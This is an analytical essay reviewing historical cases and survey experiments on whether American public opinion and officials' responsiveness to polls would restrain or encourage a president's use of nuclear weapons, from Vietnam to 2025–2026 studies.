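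### Bombing that voters could see

Both presidents were less inhibited about using conventional bombs, and voters' influence on the bombing is easier to trace. Johnson had bombed North Vietnam since early 1965. On 31 March 1968, two months after Tet had shaken public confidence in the war, he stopped the bombing of most of the North and announced that he would not run again. He stopped the rest on 31 October, five days before the election. He hoped to start peace talks and keep them going, and he knew that voters wanted them too.

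The halt shifted the bombing more than it reduced it. Aircraft that had attacked the North now attacked the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, a campaign the U.S. government did not officially acknowledge until 1970. By official counts, American aircraft dropped almost as many tons on Indochina in 1969 as in 1968.

In March 1969 Nixon extended the bombing to Cambodia, which was officially neutral. According to Trench Art's *When Richard Nixon Threatened to Nuke North Vietnam*, B-52s attacked North Vietnamese bases there under code names such as "Lunch" and "Dinner". The air force falsified its records so that the raids appeared to have hit South Vietnam. The North Vietnamese knew where the bombs were falling, so the deception cannot have been meant for them. Kissinger later argued that announcing the raids would have forced Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, to protest. That may be true, but it doesn't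 explain why the government also misled most of Congress. *The New York Times* reported the raids that May, but few readers took much notice, and the bombing continued for another year.

Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refrained from using tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept them as secret as the bombing of Cambodia. This is speculation, and in 1969 he would still have had to deal with Laird, Rogers and a doubtful staff even if the public had not known. But it fairly explains why secrecy could not help him, since falsifying Air Force records, as was done for Cambodia, could not have hidden a nuclear explosion.

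The public reacted very differently when it could see what was happening. On 30 April 1970 Nixon announced that American troops had entered Cambodia. Students closed hundreds of campuses, National Guard soldiers shot four students dead at Kent State University in Ohio, and Nixon promised to bring the troops out by the end of June. Congress then banned the use of ground troops in Cambodia but did not ban the bombing.

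Public opinion limited the number of Americans at risk, and bombing was one way to stay within that limit. American deaths fell from nearly 17,000 in 1968 to fewer than 1,000 in 1972, while aircraft did more of the fighting. Voters did not ask for the bombing, but their dislike of casualties enabled it by making ground combat more politically damaging for Nixon than air power. Opinion may have restrained the bombing in one case, the Red River dikes. American aircraft had bombed irrigation dams in Korea with little protest at home, but Kissinger's planners noted in September 1969 that bombing the dikes would cause particular problems in the United States. Nixon wanted to attack them but never ordered it. China had named the dikes in its warning to Johnson, so fear of public anger was not the only possible reason.

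Nixon was freer after the 1972 election. When peace talks broke down in December, B-52s bombed Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 to 29 December, with a pause on Christmas Day. North Vietnam counted more than 1,600 civilians killed. Nixon gave no speech to explain the bombing. In Gallup's polls, his approval fell to 51 percent in mid-January, then rose to 67 percent after he announced a peace agreement. This fits Downes's argument that voters forgive a harsh attack that seems to have ended a war. The timing of the bombing suggests that Nixon worried more about Congress than about the public. Congress was due to reconvene on 3 January, and its Democratic majority was ready to cut off money for the war. In the first days of January, Democrats in both houses voted in their party caucuses to do so.

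Congress as a whole did not cut off funds for combat until the summer of 1973. In September 1970 the Senate voted 55 to 39 against setting a date for withdrawal. But four months later Gallup found that 73 percent of Americans wanted their representatives to vote to bring all troops home by the end of 1971. Members were reluctant to vote against money for soldiers in the field. By the end of March 1973 the last combat troops had left Vietnam and North Vietnam had released its American prisoners, but Nixon was still bombing Cambodia. On 1 July, weakened by the Watergate scandal, he signed a law that ended funds for combat anywhere in Indochina after 15 August. American aircraft kept bombing Cambodia until that day.

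## Would voters hold a leader back or urge him on?

During the wars in Korea and Vietnam, pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured using atomic bombs, but did not tell them what the bombs would achieve or how many people they would kill. Political scientists have since used *survey experiments* to supply those details. They write a short news story about an imagined war, give different versions to randomly assigned groups, and compare the answers. Because the groups are assigned at random, any large difference between their answers should come from the differences in the story.

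Voters can hold a leader back only if they would object to what he plans to do. In several of these experiments, about half of Americans or more did not object to a nuclear strike. Other researchers found less support when they described the strike differently or chose a more dangerous enemy. Whether voters would restrain a president depends largely on which version is closer to the situation they would face.

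### Support for a strike that works

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an attack on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building an atomic bomb, to test whether people would refuse to use a nuclear weapon even when it was the better tool. Mostly they did not. Willingness to use it rose steeply when it was more likely than a conventional weapon to destroy the target. Those who still opposed it seemed mainly to fear a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is closer to Paul's tradition than to Tannenwald's taboo, because someone who finds an act unthinkable does not need to predict what other countries will do afterwards.

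Sagan and Valentino then tried a scenario modelled on Hiroshima. Americans seemed to have become less supportive of the atomic bombing of Japan. Just after it, 85 percent approved, but in a poll that Sagan commissioned in 2015, only 46 percent thought it had been right. The polls, however, had not asked people to choose between bombing a city and sending soldiers to invade, the choice Truman's defenders say he faced.

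*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 survey of a representative sample of Americans. In the survey's scenario, Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf in response to economic sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, an invasion that would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city in the hope of ending the war. *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Parker, 2017) summarises this scenario. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, more than half of the respondents preferred it to the invasion, and almost 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

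Another group read that the strike would kill two million civilians. Sagan told a Harvard audience that almost 60 percent still approved (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). An even larger share approved of killing 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs. Respondents were therefore somewhat reluctant to use the nuclear weapon, but most accepted deliberately killing civilians if it saved American soldiers.

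Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour the strike. Women were at least as likely as men to favour it, although in most polls they are less willing to support war. A large majority of those who favoured it thought the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president thinking of using nuclear weapons in wartime.

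*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compared Americans, whom some scholars suspected of being unusually warlike, with the British, the French and the Israelis. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the killing of civilians, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing. In all four countries, a majority or near-majority would accept the use of nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, but support fell as the number of unintended civilian deaths rose.

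This fall is hard to reconcile with the steady approval for killing two million Iranians. The results possibly differ because the American story made civilians the target. People who had already accepted the deliberate killing of 100,000 may have had little further objection to killing two million.

### When another country drops the bomb

NSC 68, a National Security Council paper of April 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that it was just. It predicted that a larger share of people abroad would have such doubts, particularly in Western Europe. Both Truman and Eisenhower feared how allies would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in Korea.

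In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Schwartz tested whether people judge another country's nuclear strike more harshly than their own government's. He ran four experiments in 2021, three with 800 to about 900 Americans each and one with about 650 Indians. He reused the laboratory and Iranian war scenarios from the earlier studies but varied which country used the weapon. The laboratory now belonged to the Islamic State, and the strike on it accidentally killed 1,000 civilians. In the Iranian scenario, the attacker aimed at a city and killed 100,000.

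| Respondents and scenario | Approved of a strike by their own government | By an ally or partner | By another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, terrorist laboratory | 53.8% | 54.3% (France) | about 40% (Russia), about 44% (Pakistan) |
| Americans, war with Iran | 53.7% | 48.9% (Israel) | not asked |
| Indians, terrorist laboratory | 55.7% | 54.5% (United States) | about 37% (Pakistan) |

In each scenario, the gap in approval between a person's own government and an ally or partner was small enough to be due to chance. In the remaining experiment, also about the laboratory, Schwartz compared nuclear and conventional weapons. Among Americans, 62.9 percent approved of an American nuclear strike and 72.8 percent of a conventional one. Approval of an identical Russian attack was 16 points lower if it was nuclear and 23.5 points lower if it was conventional. Americans therefore objected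 to a Russian nuclear strike at least partly because Russia carried it out.

Before collecting the data, Schwartz registered the opposite prediction, that people would be less willing to support an ally's strike than their own country's. He now attributes the result to loyalty to an in-group that includes friendly countries, whose violence people may even see as virtuous. He acknowledges the change, but he came up with the explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

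Schwartz concludes that leaders may have overestimated how strongly allied publics would object, but his experiments support this only indirectly. Americans who approve of a French strike on distant terrorists have nothing to fear from it, whereas the Europeans Eisenhower worried about expected their own countries to be the battlefield. The Indian respondents were closer to the situation Eisenhower feared, because they were foreigners judging an American strike. But they were not asked about destroying a city, and the Islamic State could not retaliate against India.

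### Approving a strike and wanting one

Schwartz found that 53.7 percent of people given the Iranian scenario would approve of an American strike if the president ordered it, but only 40.1 percent preferred a strike to continuing the ground war. Only about a third preferred it to withdrawing all the soldiers before Iran surrendered, and about 43 percent thought it ethical.

Many people would therefore accept a nuclear strike that they would not have chosen. The wording of the approval question encouraged this, since it began "Regardless of which option you preferred" and asked about a decision already made. Schwartz thinks leaders are likely to care more about approval than about what the public would have chosen beforehand. Approval is the better measure of public constraint, because voters can punish a president only after he has acted.

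The preference figures are a better guide to whether voters would push a reluctant president to use the bomb. Schwartz's evidence suggests they would not, at least if the president could offer them a way out of the war. But a president who already wanted to use the bomb could expect about half the country to accept it.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, who studied American attitudes to the laws of war, objected that a choice between a nuclear strike and a costly invasion is not very realistic. Schwartz added the question about withdrawal partly to meet this objection. Offering a milder option also changes what people think about Hiroshima. In 2015 pollsters repeated a 1945 question whose options included first dropping one bomb on an unpopulated area. According to War on the Rocks, 31.6 percent chose this demonstration, 28.5 percent would have done as Truman did, 2.9 percent would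 have dropped many more bombs, and 14.4 percent would have dropped none. So about 31 percent wanted to bomb cities without a demonstration, while 46 percent of Americans that year called the bombing of Japan right.

Sagan and Valentino had found no significant difference between preferring the strike and approving of it. Schwartz suggests that the norm against nuclear use may have strengthened a little between their survey and his, but two surveys with different samples are weak evidence of such a change. His approval figure may also be a poor measure of how strongly people felt, which would matter to a president concerned about who would still be angry on election day. Schwartz asked for answers on a six-point scale and then, like earlier researchers, combined them into approval and disapproval, so a person who slightly approved counted as much as an enthusiast.

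### Descriptions, laws and enemies who can retaliate

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a published debate with their critics, Sagan and Valentino wrote that after years of this research they found public support for illegal and unethical strikes deeply troubling. They proposed that researchers look for ways to reduce that support, and several exist.

Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that support for a nuclear attack fell when people were given vivid information about how it would harm civilians. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, lowered support for bombing by first drawing people's attention to ethics and the laws of war. Other experiments lowered support by describing environmental damage or by telling people that political leaders opposed nuclear use. Some people still supported the strike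 after reading what it would do, and Schwartz, who reviews these experiments, points out that none of them found an absolute prohibition.

Support for nuclear use is also low when the enemy has nuclear weapons or when a crisis involves countries that depend on the United States to deter such an enemy. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko (2022), in *Under the Umbrella*, found little support for it in Japan, South Korea or the United States. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed being the first to use nuclear weapons against Russia or North Korea, even if those countries had threatened to use theirs. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian respondents were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in an imagined war with NATO in the Baltic region.

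Schwartz treats the studies of Russia and North Korea as an easy test of the norm, since people may be afraid of retaliation rather than opposed to the weapon. Voters who fear retaliation are making a strategic calculation, and they would usually reach the same answer as the president. He would hold back in such a war regardless of the polls, so their opposition would not be public constraint as defined here. A war like Vietnam is a better test because the enemy had no bomb.

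Most of the disagreement between the two groups of studies comes from differences in the scenarios researchers describe. In the studies with high support, a nuclear strike has a clear military benefit, the enemy cannot retaliate, and respondents often choose between two bad options. In the others, respondents learn more about the victims and the law, or face an enemy that can retaliate. Asking about approval also raises measured support, because it counts people who dislike the strike but would accept the president's decision.

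Carpenter and Montgomery consider the laboratory and Iran scenarios unrealistically hard tests of the norm. Schwartz answers that a test has to be hard, because anyone can oppose nuclear weapons in peacetime or when they would do no good. He compares the norm against torture, whose weakness became clear only after the attacks of September 2001, when torture seemed to offer Americans some benefit and the norm gave way. This is a good reply to the complaint that the scenarios are severe, but a weaker one to the complaint that they are incomplete, because they leave out the photographs, survivors and lawyers that a real strike on a city would involve.

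People may also give the answer they think researchers expect. Schwartz cites a study in which he and two colleagues found no sign that people hid their true opinions on nuclear weapons, though some did on chemical ones. He also cites an experiment in which telling people more about the researchers' aims did not significantly change their answers. But neither result rules out the influence of the story's own details. A reader told that the nuclear strike will save 20,000 soldiers can reason from that figure without guessing what anyone wants him to say.

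### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* describes a survey that was under way at the time. Carpenter's Human Security Lab and the polling company YouGov questioned 750 American veterans and serving personnel between 9 and 23 June. The share who thought the president should keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten points during those two weeks.

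Over the whole period, only 32 percent wanted the president to keep that authority. Another 47 percent would allow nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21 percent would never allow it. Among those who favoured limits, 62 percent would permit nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, and 44 percent wanted somebody besides the president to authorise their use. When asked to imagine being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 44 percent said they would obey and 42 percent said they would refuse. Most of the rest expressed reluctance or said it would depend.

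The ten-point fall is weak evidence for Carpenter's view that the nuclear taboo may be getting stronger. It comes from comparing three phases of the survey, and if each had about 250 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of eight to ten points. The question was also about who should decide, and people may distrust a particular president without objecting to the weapon. Support for limits had risen since a similar survey in July 2024, when another president was in office, and some respondents said they would obey an order to bomb a city only if they trusted the president's motives. Some of the 47 percent might also consider the expected loss of 20,000 soldiers an extreme circumstance.

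An article in Iran Daily, apparently by members of the same team, reports a more direct challenge to Sagan and Valentino. The researchers asked civilians and military people about a nuclear strike to end a gruelling ground war. Most of both groups opposed it, and many considered the question immoral. The result needs confirmation from a better source, since an Iranian newspaper had good reason to print it.

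*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (June 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. The surveys again describe a war with Iran. In one version, many American soldiers have already died and capturing Tehran would probably kill another 100. The president's generals offer him a "shock strategy" of dropping a large nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians.

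The researchers found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected deaths among American soldiers rose. Support for a strike was especially likely to increase among people with strong punitive attitudes, which fits Sagan and Valentino's finding about the death penalty. The researchers explain such results partly by psychic numbing, the tendency of people's feelings not to keep up with the number of victims. This might be why approval was as high for two million Iranian deaths as for 100,000. They also found that people judge an option by comparing it with the alternatives offered, which may be why adding a demonstration or a withdrawal changes responses so much. Opponents of nuclear weapons who change their minds when the casualty estimate rises are unlikely to restrain a president in a long war, because the estimate would be highest when the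 president was most tempted to use the weapons.

### What a president could learn from the polls

These studies suggest that about half of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if the United States were in a costly war with a country that had no nuclear weapons and a single strike seemed likely to end it. A president could raise that figure by talking about soldiers' lives. A president whose voters were older Republicans could expect even less opposition from them. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, therefore argues that a president should need the vice president's approval for a first strike and the attorney general's certification that it is legal.

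The polls would give a president no reason to overrule generals who doubt that the weapon would work. Press and colleagues found that support depended heavily on the weapon's advantage, and in Korea and Vietnam that advantage was usually in doubt. In such cases, voters would also be against using it.

A president would also have less control over what voters hear than the researchers had. In a real war, senators, retired generals and allied governments would dispute the casualty estimates and propose other plans, which nobody does in the experiments. Reporters would describe the burned and the dead much as Koch and Wells did. If both parties backed the strike, though, Baum and Potter's account of American journalism suggests that voters would hear much less of this. The president could also act before any debate began. Whether officials pay attention to such polls is a separate question,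 which experiments on officials address more directly.

### Imagined wars and real ones

Sagan and Valentino admit that a thought experiment cannot recreate the urgency and emotion Americans felt in 1945. They call theirs a conservative test, meaning support would probably be higher in a real war. That may be true after an attack like Pearl Harbor, when many people want revenge.

Polls from actual wars give some reason to doubt that voters would urge a leader on. Only 28 percent of Americans wanted to use the atomic bomb in Korea in August 1950, and about a quarter favoured atomic ground weapons in Vietnam in early 1968. Both figures are less than half of what Sagan and Valentino found in 2015 when they asked about an imaginary war. But Gallup and Harris did not tell people that the bomb would end the war or how many soldiers it would save, and in both wars the enemy had nuclear-armed backers.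 The comparison therefore cannot settle whether real wars make people more cautious or whether the researchers' stories made the bomb look unusually useful.

People who answer a survey also risk nothing. Even if they have a son in the army or relatives in the enemy's country, the hypothetical war does not endanger them. Respondents read for a few minutes and answer alone, whereas a voter in wartime would have weeks to hear from friends, priests and politicians, and his first reaction might not last until the next election.

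In the laboratory scenario, people judged a strike that had already taken place, and in the Iranian one they had to assume that the estimates were roughly right. A president would have to order a real strike without knowing whether the enemy would surrender, and voters would judge him by what happened next. After the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, Nixon's approval recovered only when he could announce a peace agreement.

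## Do officials change their advice when they learn what the public wants?

A poll can restrain or encourage a president only if he or his advisers pay attention to it. Scholars have argued since the 1920s over whether officials pay attention to public opinion. For most of that time, they could only compare polls with policies after the fact. In the past decade or so, several teams have instead shown legislators, officers and government staff invented polls and asked them what they would recommend.

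### Does policy follow opinion?

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that ordinary people knew too little about the wider world to judge it. The political scientist Gabriel Almond wrote in 1950 that most Americans had moods about foreign policy rather than settled views. For the next two decades scholars mostly agreed that public opinion on foreign affairs was volatile and incoherent, and that governments paid little attention to it. In a 1992 review of the debate, Ole Holsti named this view the Almond–Lippmann consensus. Some officials shared it. "To hell with public opinion," one at the State Department told Bernard Cohen, who published a book on the subject in 1973.

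The Vietnam War led many scholars to reconsider the public's influence on policy. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared American polls and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that opinion and policy often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and people cared about the issue. They thought that opinion affected policy more than the reverse. In 2005, however, Lawrence Jacobs and Page compared officials' views on foreign policy with those of the public and several other groups outside government. Business leaders and experts seemed to influence officials, but the public seemed to have little or no effect once Jacobs and Page accounted for these groups.

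Comparisons like these cannot show whether public opinion influenced policy. A president may have persuaded the public to support what he already planned to do, and a shock such as an enemy attack can move voters and officials together. Policy can also match opinion by coincidence, as Truman's did in the summer of 1950.

An experiment avoids the first two difficulties because researchers invent the poll result, so neither officials nor outside events can have caused it.

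### Israeli legislators and a raid into Lebanon

In July 2015 Tomz and colleagues began writing to every sitting member of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, and to every former member since 1996 they could find. Their questionnaire, which appears in *Supplementary Information For “Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies”*, describes a scenario in which ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border to seize hostages in an Israeli town. The army catches some of them, but others escape back into Lebanon. The government is considering sending special forces and aircraft against their bases, and the security establishment is divided.

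One group of legislators then read that the public strongly supported an attack, with more than 75 percent of voters in favor and citizens demonstrating for it and writing to their representatives. The other group read that the public was just as strongly against it. Support for the attack was 16 percentage points higher in the first group, according to *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025). Smetana, Sukin and colleagues later ran a similar experiment about nuclear weapons.

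Tomz and colleagues contacted 288 people, and 87 answered. With about 43 in each group, a gap of 16 points amounts to seven people, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. But few experiments reach people who have helped a government decide whether to attack, and this sample is unusually senior. Forty-three percent had been a minister or deputy minister, and about four of the 87 had been prime minister or vice prime minister.

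Tomz and colleagues also asked the legislators what would happen to a government that went to war against strong public opposition, or stayed out of a war the public strongly wanted. The legislators expected that defying the public would hurt a government politically. This is more direct evidence of public constraint than the 16 points, because an official might also follow a poll out of a belief that a democracy should do what its people want. Three-quarters of the respondents had left the Knesset, so they had no seat to lose. They may have been remembering their fear of voters, or they may have found it easier than a sitting minister would to respect the public's wishes in principle.

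### Choosing leaders rather than moving them

Tomz and colleagues also tested selection, the other way voters might affect decisions on force. For this test they surveyed voters rather than legislators, in Israel in March 2016 and in the United States in April and September 2017.

Each Israeli compared four pairs of imaginary parties. A table gave each party's policies on economics, security and religion, its leader's sex, political experience and military rank, and whether it was one of the three largest parties. The researchers drew every entry at random, so a dovish party was as likely as a hawkish one to be led by a former senior officer. Such differences therefore averaged out when they compared how people judged dovish and hawkish parties. The Americans judged candidates in a similar experiment.

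Selection is plausible because positions on security mattered as much to voters in both countries as positions on economics and religion, and far more than traits such as sex, race or experience.

But the experiment made security hard to overlook. Before choosing, the Israelis had to mark the rows of the table on which the two parties differed, which few voters do before an election. "Hawkish" and "dovish" are also very broad labels, so a vote for a hawkish party hardly shows support for any particular weapon.

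### Patrols, Somalia and sanctions

Other researchers have since found similar effects in other countries and on other questions. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia reported in 2022 that British members of Parliament were 19 percentage points more likely to support military patrols in the South China Sea after learning that the public supported them. The issue was distant for most British voters and probably for many of the MPs, and an MP with no firm view could easily adopt the public's.

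Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, asked whether public opinion also sways unelected officials, whom most earlier studies had ignored. American military officers were 15 points more likely to support an operation in Somalia when the public favoured it than when the public opposed it. Officers do not face elections, so fear of losing office cannot directly explain this. They may have been thinking of the president's difficulties, or they may have doubted that an unpopular operation would last long enough to succeed, a lesson many American officers took from Vietnam.

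Anton Peez and Felix Bethke found in 2025 that public opinion also affected American foreign-policy practitioners' views on sanctions against Russia. Smetana and colleagues are encouraged that the effects on military force are similar, between 15 and 19 points. This similarity is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because an experiment in which officials ignored the poll would have been harder to publish.

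### Polls and a nuclear strike on Iran

Officials might well listen to voters about patrolling a distant sea but ignore them about using a nuclear weapon, which is a much weightier decision. Smetana and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and describe their results as the first experimental evidence on the question. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 103 members of the British Parliament, along with 420 American and 406 British government employees who worked on policy. They reached the legislators through a regular survey by the polling company Survation and recruited the employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

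Each participant imagined being national security adviser to the president or prime minister and read a classified memorandum about each of three crises. In the first, intelligence indicates that Iran is planning a major attack on American or British troops in the Middle East, possibly with chemical weapons. The president or prime minister publicly warns that any chemical attack will bring "a devastating nuclear response". Iran attacks anyway, with missiles and nerve agents, and kills at least 4,700 American or British troops and 6,100 local civilians.

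The adviser then has two options. A limited number of nuclear missiles would have a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile but would cause significant collateral damage. A large number of conventional missiles would have a moderate chance and would cause some collateral damage. The government is divided. Some of the government employees read that, in polls taken before the attack, 81 percent of citizens had supported a nuclear response to chemical weapons. Others read that 81 percent had opposed it, and about a third read nothing about polls.

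The figures below are the shares who thought they would likely advise a nuclear strike and the shares who thought their leader would likely prefer one.

| Respondents | Would advise a strike, public opposed | Would advise a strike, public in favour | Expected leader to prefer a strike, public opposed | Expected leader to prefer a strike, public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
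| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| UK legislators | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

Public support raised the share of the Americans who favoured the nuclear strike from a minority to a majority. Neither British group had a majority in favour in either condition, which fits Dill and colleagues' finding that the British public is more reluctant than the American public.

Among government employees, differences this large would almost never arise by chance. The result for legislators' advice is less certain. If polls had no effect, a gap at least as large as theirs would still arise by chance about five times in a hundred (p = .054), which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Smetana and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable because the 16-point gap is the same as among the British employees. The difference in what legislators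 expected the prime minister to do could easily be chance (p = .377), so there is little evidence that the poll changed their expectations.

Employees who had read nothing about polls generally gave answers between those of the other two groups. Public support therefore seems to have made some people readier to advise a strike, and public opposition seems to have made others less ready. These results resemble both public enabling and public constraint, though only in the advice employees gave.

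The last two columns also show that respondents in every group thought their leader more willing to use nuclear weapons than they were themselves. One likely reason is that he had promised to. Smetana and colleagues included this public threat because a leader who makes one and then backs down may look weak to voters. They assume that opinion would matter much less in a crisis without an explicit public threat. No president had made such a promise in Korea or Vietnam, so their results may exaggerate how much a poll would have mattered in those wars.

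### After a nuclear attack, and in another country

In the second crisis North Korea ignores a similar warning. It fires two nuclear missiles, one at an American or British carrier group and one at the South Korean port of Busan. About 4,100 of the country's own troops die, as do 4,000 South Korean troops and 34,500 South Korean civilians. More respondents favoured a nuclear response than in the Iranian case, and the poll, now 83 percent for or against, made less difference to them. It raised support by 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. (A misprint in the results section leaves the country unclear, but the introduction and the discussion both name the British.)

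The poll had even less influence on what respondents expected of their own leaders. The share who thought a nuclear response likely rose by 6 points among American employees and 8 points among British employees, and fell slightly among legislators.

Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion matters less once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. But North Korea also has more nuclear weapons to fire, while Iran has none, so respondents may have been thinking about how to destroy the remaining missiles or avoid provoking their use. Either way, officials seem to give public opinion less weight when they think they have compelling reasons of their own, as Johnson did over Vietnam.

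Respondents were only observers in the third crisis, in which Pakistan drops four small nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir and India's prime minister, who had threatened nuclear retaliation, considers what to do. When respondents read that 82 percent of Indians supported nuclear retaliation, rather than that 82 percent opposed it, the share who thought he would prefer it rose from 61 to 82 percent among American employees, from 58 to 83 percent among British employees, and from 64 to 77 percent among legislators. All three increases were statistically significant.

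These effects are much larger than the 6 and 8 points for the respondents' own leaders in the Korean crisis, although both cases concern retaliation for a nuclear attack. Smetana and colleagues attribute the difference to people's familiar tendency to see their own side as principled and foreigners as swayed by domestic politics. The respondents may also have known little about India's prime minister and so relied heavily on the poll.

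If foreign governments reason the same way, public opinion can affect a crisis even when the leader ignores it, because public support makes his threats more believable. Governments would then have a motive to cultivate a public that accepts nuclear weapons. Smetana and colleagues note that many Russian nuclear threats since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine have appeared only in Russian-language media, apparently for people at home. It is unknown whether Western officials would take a Russian or Chinese opinion poll as seriously as an Indian one.

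### Imagined advisers and lopsided polls

People who play the national security adviser for a few minutes don't face the consequences of their advice. They won't lose their jobs if the public turns on the president, which may make them less attentive to polls than real advisers. Their advice also won't kill anybody, which may make them more willing to recommend the bomb. It is not known how far these two biases cancel out.

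The invented polls were also far more one-sided than most real ones. Americans were split much more evenly over using the atomic bomb in Korea by late 1951, and over the hypothetical wars in later experiments. A president who receives an evenly split poll learns mainly that the country is divided.

Support was no more than 19 percent in one version of the Iranian poll and 81 percent in the other, a gap of at least 62 points, and advice to strike differed by 16 to 23 points. If advice changes in proportion to public support, which no one has tested, a 10-point rise in public support would raise support among advisers by only about three or four points. Approval of using the bomb in Korea rose by 12 to 22 points between August 1950 and November 1951. On the same assumption, that rise would have persuaded three to eight advisers in a hundred, and Truman consulted far fewer than a hundred.

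Respondents may have given the poll extra weight because it appeared in a short memorandum. A director of national intelligence would be unlikely to brief a president on domestic polling during a chemical attack, so readers would naturally assume the figure was included for a reason. The poll also predated the attack. A real adviser would have to guess how opinion had changed since 4,700 soldiers died, and might reasonably think the old figure was no longer very useful.

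Using government employees as subjects is another weakness. Smetana and colleagues defend this as a compromise because sitting advisers are almost impossible to recruit in useful numbers, and people who work on policy have some experience of how it is made. But a policy official may work on farm subsidies or school meals. After reading that four-fifths of the public opposed a nuclear strike, 34 percent of the American employees still thought they would probably advise one, which is a high figure for people meant to resemble a president's closest advisers.

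Most people who have worked closely with nuclear policy seem to be more cautious than the public. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons* describes a study in which the vast majority of respondents opposed using nuclear weapons in all four scenarios, and elites were even more reluctant than the general public. The strongest evidence comes from war games, in which teams of officials act out a crisis while umpires tell them what the enemy does next. Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 political-military games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War and found that the players seldom used nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none.

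Players in Pauly's war games had no voters to answer to, so their reluctance to use nuclear weapons must have come from something else, such as strategic calculation, norms or a habit of caution. They also had hours or days to hear one another's objections, whereas survey respondents read two options and pick one. The players' reluctance does not contradict Smetana and colleagues, who expected officials to be reluctant and therefore regard nuclear weapons as a hard test of whether public opinion can sway them. Pauly's evidence concerns officials' initial willingness to use nuclear weapons, while the experiments measure how much a poll changes it. If only one adviser in ten favours a strike, a poll that persuades one or two more is unlikely to change the outcome, but it could matter much more in an evenly split group.

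Even if an adviser changes his recommendation, a president may set advice aside, as Eisenhower did with Malott's. The Israeli study comes closest to testing real decision-makers, because some of its respondents had been ministers, but they were judging a conventional raid.

The nuclear experiment also led to a public dispute, which began on social media after a critical response from Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of disarmament groups. Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"* presents the exchange. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) defended the work on the researchers' behalf and argued that scholars should keep analysis separate from advocacy. The experiment's result supports campaigners' belief that public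 opposition can restrain officials, but it also implies that a vengeful public could encourage officials to use nuclear weapons.

### Do leaders answer to voters or to insiders?

Elizabeth Saunders offers the most developed alternative in *The Insiders' Game* (2024). She argues that democratic leaders deciding on war bargain mainly with other elites, such as legislators, generals and senior civilian officials. These people know more about the war than voters do and have more power over it. A general can resign or leak, and a senator can hold hearings. A leader therefore tries to keep enough of them on his side, and may trade a say over strategy or concessions on unrelated policy for their support or silence.

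In Saunders's account, this bargaining tends to favour war. A president from the more dovish party, usually a Democrat, has the most reason to fear that hawks will call him weak, so he may fight a war he doubts to avoid a quarrel with them. Republican presidents face less resistance when they want to use force and may plan carelessly as a result. Leaders can do much of this bargaining without ever learning what the median voter thinks. Maxey concludes from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that the problem for American democracy is less public opinion itself than the way elites misuse or bypass public consent.

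Saunders's theory fits some nuclear decisions well. Two senators' anger about an earlier British veto helped undo Truman's promise to Attlee, and Laird and Rogers opposed Nixon's 1969 escalation from inside the cabinet. But her theory is more about decisions to fight than the choice of weapon, and the hawkish pressure she describes did not lead Truman or Eisenhower to use the bomb in Korea, or Johnson to use it in Vietnam.

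Voters still matter in Saunders's account. An unhappy general or senator is dangerous partly because he can tell the public something it would not otherwise know. Baum and Potter similarly argue that voters need an opposition to alert them. A president who gives way to a senator may therefore be acting on a guess about how voters would react if the senator spoke out. In that case, public opinion reaches the president through insiders, and it is hard to say whether the insiders or the public constrained him.

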